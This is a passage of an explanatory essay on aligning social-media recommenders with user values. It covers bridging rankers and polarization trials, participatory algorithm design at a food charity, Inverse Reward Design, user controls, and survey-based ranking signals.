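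According to the paper's subtitle, polarization can be reduced "without sacrificing engagement". Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X in the browsers the team could observe, so these changes amount to a loss of about 7% on Facebook and a gain of about 11% on X. YouTube's penalty on tabloid-style videos initially reduced its watch time by 0.5%, so a company would hardly consider a 7% loss negligible.

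The average for X may also be too favourable. The supplement gives nearly identical time figures for the two bridging rankers alone and for all five rankers together, even though Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute. A plain average of the five separate estimates is a gain of only 0.13 minutes. The published averages may therefore describe two rankers instead of five.

### What small effects mean

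An earlier experiment with a browser extension also shifted partisan feeling. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; the study appeared in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to look for eight kinds of partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes in political posts on X. The extension moved posts that showed at least four of them down the feed for one group and inserted more such posts for another. The study followed 1,256 people for ten days, with the changes active for the last seven. Those who saw less hostility became 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 points colder than theirs. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no such change in the survey afterwards.

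Stray, Baker and colleagues compare this 2.1 with their own 1.5, but the 2.1 measures warmth towards the other party and the 1.5 measures the gap between parties. Piccardi and colleagues also recruited only people whose feeds contained political posts and asked them to use X every day in a browser, which gave the change a better chance of working. Nobody knows whether its effect lasts, as Beckwith noted in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*.

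The experiments that Meta ran with outside academics during the 2020 election found nothing comparable. They gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshares for others, and showed a third group fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected polarization. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* attributes the difference to Meta having tested different algorithms. This is plausible, since Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, whereas Facebook's chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70%.

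The results may not conflict, though. Cunningham and colleagues report that Meta's changes moved broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and 0.027 is within that range. By the rule of thumb above, a simple comparison would need about 22,000 people in each group to detect an effect of that size. The Challenge could use fewer because it compared people's answers with their own earlier ones.

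Platforms have the same difficulty with their own products. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. One company told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found well-being much harder to affect.

One reading of all this is that ranking matters little. People's happiness depends on their health, work and families, and their feelings about a political party have formed over decades, so it would be surprising if reordering posts changed either much.

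Well-being surveys do seem able to detect an effect of social media, however. In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people gave up Facebook or Instagram. Those who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to internal documents quoted in Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). We can learn little about ranking from this, because giving up Facebook removes the whole service and people know they have done it.

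The other reading is that trials on individuals miss most of ranking's effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues give three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted their rankers. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens. People who become less polarized also share less polarizing material, which would affect their friends. And if constructive posts reached more readers, journalists and politicians would have a reason to write them.

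The point about phones is the most straightforward, since participants probably kept seeing their ordinary feeds for part of each day. The argument from creators' incentives may matter more. MSI is good evidence that such incentives are real, but it also suggests that they can do harm. Its immediate effect on users was neutral or slightly good, and the harm that Facebook's staff described came largely from publishers and political parties adapting to it. If a platform rewarded bridging posts, some authors would become more conciliatory, while others would learn which phrases the classifier scores highly. A full rollout could therefore have a larger effect than the trial, but not necessarily a better one.

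For well-being, the first reading has more support, since even a change as large as MSI made no visible difference to the people who got it. For polarization, trials on individuals can't settle the question, because the treated and control groups read many of the same authors. A platform could learn more by changing the ranking for whole countries or communities and comparing them with others. Members of the Challenge team are building open-source recommenders for users of Bluesky, a smaller network, but authors have little reason to adapt to them unless many of their readers switch.

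Broad measures such as well-being indexes therefore work better for checking a major redesign over many months than for choosing between two versions of a feed after two weeks. Facebook's analysts found that even questions about satisfaction with the company were often too noisy to help with those everyday decisions. Answers to questions about specific experiences, such as whether someone was bullied in the past week, shift more readily in response to a change.

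## Learning values from the people affected

A company can use well-being surveys and polarization scales to check whether a change helped, but it still decides what counts as helping. Stray and colleagues wanted the people affected to have more say in that decision. They suggested involving these people in the design of recommenders, letting them adjust the rankings while using the system, and giving their considered judgments more weight than their clicks.

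### Allocating food by vote

The paper's main example of participation comes from 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh. The charity takes calls from shops and caterers with surplus food, picks an organisation such as a shelter or food pantry to receive it, and finds a volunteer to drive it there. Dispatchers made these matches by hand, often choosing whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more evenly, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending more to poorer areas could mean longer drives.

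Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year designing a matching algorithm with 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of hypothetical recipients and said which should get a donation. From the answers, a program estimated how much each of eight factors mattered to that person:

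score = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + β₃ × weeks since last donation + …

This has the same form as a platform's ranking score, but each participant has their own weights (the βs), which come from judgments about who should receive food rather than from predictions of clicks.

Participants could also write scoring rules themselves. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten chose the learned model to represent them and five chose their own rules. One of the five, who thought policy should start from principles, kept his rules even though they reproduced his answers with 76% accuracy, compared with 90% for the learned model.

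For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. With m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and the last none. Suppose three voters rank the options X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X:

- X gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 points.
- Y gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points.
- Z gets 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 points.

Y wins, although a majority put X first. That may be a sensible compromise, since two voters put X last and nobody put Y last. But the result also depends on Z. If Z drops out, each voter gives one point to whichever of X and Y they prefer, and X wins 3 to 2. The pool of candidate posts for a feed changes constantly, so a post that nobody much wants could reverse the order of two others by entering or leaving the pool.

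The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, and all but one thought it should depend on the group's role. On average they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. This gave each employee's model about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient organisation's model 3. The participants reasoned that the staff knew the whole operation, but this weighting left the charity, which already ran the system, with nearly half the votes.

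In *WeBuildAI*, the team then ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index, which runs from 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 if one gets them all, was 42 for the algorithm and 68 for the dispatchers. With the algorithm, the median poverty rate in the areas receiving food rose from 18.3% to 21.6% and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, so the expected conflict between fairness and distance did not appear. But the comparison probably overstates the algorithm's advantage, because the simulation included only some of the practical constraints that dispatchers faced.

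Participants also said that the process was fair and that helping to build the algorithm made them trust it more. One volunteer thought the algorithm was fair but trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

### Who takes part

The clients who eat the donated food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explained that clients usually don't know how the donations reach them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. The researchers recruited volunteers through the charity's mailing list, and all but one of the participants were white.

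*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020), another paper from the July 2020 workshop, warned about such gaps. It describes how participation can go wrong, which it calls "participation-washing", but proposes no new method. People already do much unpaid work for machine learning, often without knowing it, when they solve image puzzles to log in or when their clicks train a model. Companies also consult users in short workshops and may then ignore what they hear. Sloane and colleagues contrast this with long partnerships in which communities share in the benefits, and they doubt that a company can offer such partnerships while its products depend on extracting data.

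Their argument about cost is the most damaging for recommenders. A technology company expects to add another million users at little extra expense, but a consultation has to start again in each new community. Stray and colleagues rejected current practice partly because it was too slow for billions of users, and a year of interviews with 23 people would be even harder to repeat on that scale.

The food project does fairly well by the standards of this critique. Participants received $10 an hour, could inspect the model that represented them, and had a vote in every recommendation. A human dispatcher made the final decision, as nearly all participants wanted. The method also suited the problem, because Lee and colleagues used factors that people could understand and had about five seconds to rank the recipients. They did not think the method was ready for decisions needed in under a second,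 so in its present form it is unsuitable for most feeds.

A platform could ask a smaller, representative group to vote on general policy instead of individual posts, but it would then have to act on the result. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without visible results can cause "participation fatigue". *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) found that users in recommender research still mainly evaluate designers' existing ideas, and that the field has few working examples of anything else. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using Lee and colleagues' voting scheme to govern AI systems built from many contributors' models, but the researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

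### Treating an objective as evidence

Stray and colleagues noticed that recommenders cause fewer problems where people state what they want, as in a search engine or an online shop, and that the most troublesome ones have passive interfaces, such as endless feeds and videos that play automatically. They therefore proposed that recommenders learn values through continuing interaction, and suggested Inverse Reward Design as one possible basis.

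Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, started from the fact that designers make mistakes when they write down an objective. Their system doesn't take the written objective as the definition of what the designer wants. It takes it as evidence, on the assumption that the designer chose something that worked well in the settings they had in mind:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

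Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, M is the setting they wrote it for, and w is one candidate for what they really want. φ̃ describes what the system does in M when it follows w̃, so w·φ̃ measures how good that behaviour is according to w. P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand, and β is how competent the system assumes the designer to be. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every objective the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) means that w̃ supports w only if it leads to behaviour that scores better under w than the alternatives would have.

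A feed can illustrate the idea, although the paper's examples involve robots. Suppose a team tests its system on posts from friends and family, where all comments are friendly, and then decides to reward comments. The team may value every comment equally, or it may value friendly comments at +1 and hostile ones at −1. No objective could have produced hostile comments in the test, so both readings evaluate every possible test result the same way. The formula therefore leaves their probabilities unchanged, at say 50% each.

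The system must then choose between a political post that will draw 20 hostile comments and a family post that will draw 8 friendly ones. Taken literally, the objective favours the political post by 20 to 8. If the system gives the two readings equal weight, the political post scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−20) = 0 and the family post scores 8. A more cautious system compares the worst cases, −20 and 8, and also chooses the family post. Facebook's points for "meaningful social interactions" had a similar problem when publishers began to provoke arguments.

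Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small maps. The designer had planned for dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the terrain on the test maps was lava. A robot that followed the written objective could drive into the lava. A robot that inferred the range of possible objectives and planned for the worst of them reliably avoided lava in the simplest version of the test. Every method did worse when the robot first had to classify the terrain, because it could mistake lava for the target. That harder version is closer to a social media feed, which depends on classifiers and predictions throughout.

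Caution also has a drawback, because the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. A feed built this way might avoid new creators and subjects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to help, which would make the method interactive. Another approach, which Stray and colleagues also cite, lets a designer write a separate objective for each setting. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines these objectives by treating each as an observation of one underlying goal.

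Neither method improves a designer's goals. If a team wants more comments because they bring in advertising money, a system that infers this goal perfectly will achieve it more effectively. To learn what users value, the system needs evidence from users.

### Controls that few people touch

User controls are the most direct source of such evidence, but most platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said that, apart from following accounts, only a few percent of users change them. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a court case, reported that only 0.72% of people hid the like counts on their posts when they had to turn the setting on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

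The default evidently matters a lot. But the second figure implies that 65% of people turned the counts back on, so people do use a control when they notice that something they want is missing. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold through changes such as making them more visible. Low use is therefore weak evidence that people are content with their feeds.

A rarely used control can also improve the feed for everyone. Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of a post to train a model that predicted what people would dislike. Adding these predictions to the ranking raised survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3% and reduced the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%. But organised groups can use the same buttons to bury posts they oppose, so some platforms limit how much such signals count.

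Several companies now hope that people will describe what they want in ordinary language. According to *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026), Meta announced on October 13, 2026 that Facebook would have controls that accept written descriptions of a person's interests. A language model interprets the text, and recommendations can change within the same session. A request such as "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" is easier to write than to find in a menu. Participants at Cunningham and colleagues' earlier workshop saw promise in an assistant that takes such requests, but doubted that people who ignore simple buttons would write full sentences to it.

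Stray is trying a different approach with Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University. Their MySky feed runs on Bluesky and had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026, as DiResta and Kramer (2026) reported in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*. A settings panel shows each stage of the ranking. Users can set what share of the feed comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, familiar authors and topics, and posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. Other sliders set how much weight the ranking gives to predicted engagement, politics, and how constructive a post appears.

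MySky's ranking is much easier to inspect and change than an ordinary feed's, but users don't define "constructive" themselves. According to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), the score rewards qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and compassion, and penalises scapegoating and moral outrage. The score builds on classifiers from Perspective, the Jigsaw service that is about to close. MySky doesn't yet accept written instructions, though it may in future. The number of people who read the feed doesn't show how many have moved a slider.

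Controls such as sliders would address only part of the paper's concern, even if many people used them, because each person can change only their own feed. When a navigation app redirects traffic onto a street, the residents need a say in what the app shows other people.

### Judgments on reflection

The paper's last direction starts from the observation that many people say they watch more television than they would endorse afterwards, and some feel the same about social media. Stray and colleagues point to arguments in political philosophy, bioethics and AI alignment that informed, considered judgments are better than immediate ones.

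A click records that something caught a person's attention, but not why. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which Vendrov co-wrote, argues that observed choices mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, and that the choices alone don't show which is which. A system may be unable to tell someone who scrolls for an hour to feel less lonely from someone who enjoys every minute. Asking people later gives them a chance to say which it was.

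Stray and colleagues proposed a monthly usage review that asks people to reflect before they rate the past month. They compare it to the "regret test" used in the technology industry. The best-known version of that test comes from the writer Nir Eyal, who advises designers to ask whether people would regret an action if they knew everything the designer knows.

But a monthly rating is hard to use for ranking. Someone who sees 100 posts a day gives one rating for about 3,000 of them, and the rating doesn't show which ones were a waste of time. It also depends on what the summary includes and what the person remembers. Shah's worry that people judge too sternly in retrospect applies here too.

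Item-level surveys, which ask about a single post, are the closest thing platforms already use. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had them. A small random sample of users answers a question such as whether a post was worth their time, and a model learns to predict everyone else's answers. In 2020 Facebook added these predictions to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

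That is a large effect for a question that doesn't mention accuracy. But the predictions are rough. One platform said they typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they explain about 4% of the variation. Wording also matters, because people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

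A company can also word a survey question to get the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees said the company adopted the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Comparing survey answers with a measure can be a legitimate way to check the measure. But a company is not learning values from its users if it has already decided what to demote and then looks for a question whose answers support that decision.

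Meta's more recent work shows how the company's goals can shape its survey questions. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, asked people how likely they were to return to a platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. The team collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding these answers to a model that predicted whether people would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not improve its accuracy.

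The team then trained a model to predict the new answers, raised videos with high predicted scores and lowered those with low ones. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of content fell by 1.36%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. All three changes are small improvements. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not establish any longer-term value to users.

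A more basic problem is that a person with a compulsive habit could truthfully answer "very likely" and still wish it weren't true. The question that came closer to measuring considered judgment failed to predict next-day use, so a company that selects surveys by how well they predict retention could discard the question that is more useful to its users.

Following people's stated preferences also has risks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that its engagement ranking chose for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced angry and hostile partisan content, but it could also strengthen echo chambers, in which people mainly encounter their own side. Users might be happier with such a feed even if it left society worse off, and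 surveys of individual preferences do not resolve that conflict.

### When people do something else

A system that accepts instructions needs a way to handle behaviour that contradicts them. Trattner imagines a person who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend awaits test results. The results are good and the person moves on, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness. If the person asks it to stop and then reads one more article, it is unclear whether they have changed their mind.

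Meta combines written instructions with its existing signals. Under a simple version of that approach, an instruction might lower a topic's score by 1 and each later view might raise it by 0.1, so ten views would cancel the request without the user ever knowing. Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last as long as the platform said it would, unless the user deliberately changes it. A softer request to "show less" can remain adjustable. The platform should also explain what it will show instead.

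This seems right for clear instructions, because behaviour is ambiguous. People finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they want to check whether it is true. But instructions can be ambiguous too. Someone who asks for less politics may still want to know about an election, and someone who asks for no disasters may still want to know about a flood on their own street. Edelman and colleagues make a related criticism of plain text as a record of values, which is that it doesn't show how a value applies in a new situation. They favour more structured models of what people care about and why, but describe these as still mostly theoretical.

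Inverse Reward Design suggests a workable compromise, which is to treat an instruction as good evidence of what a person wants in the situations they had in mind and weaker evidence in others. The system should therefore follow the instruction in familiar cases and ask about unfamiliar ones. It should ask sparingly, because asking people after every lapse whether they still want a topic hidden pressures them to give up.

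European law leaves most of this open. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling, but it gives users no general right to a full reset, according to Trattner. The European Commission's voluntary guidelines for protecting minors go further and recommend feedback controls with lasting effects. Trattner adds that better controls can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. Uptake figures so far suggest that this group includes nearly all users.
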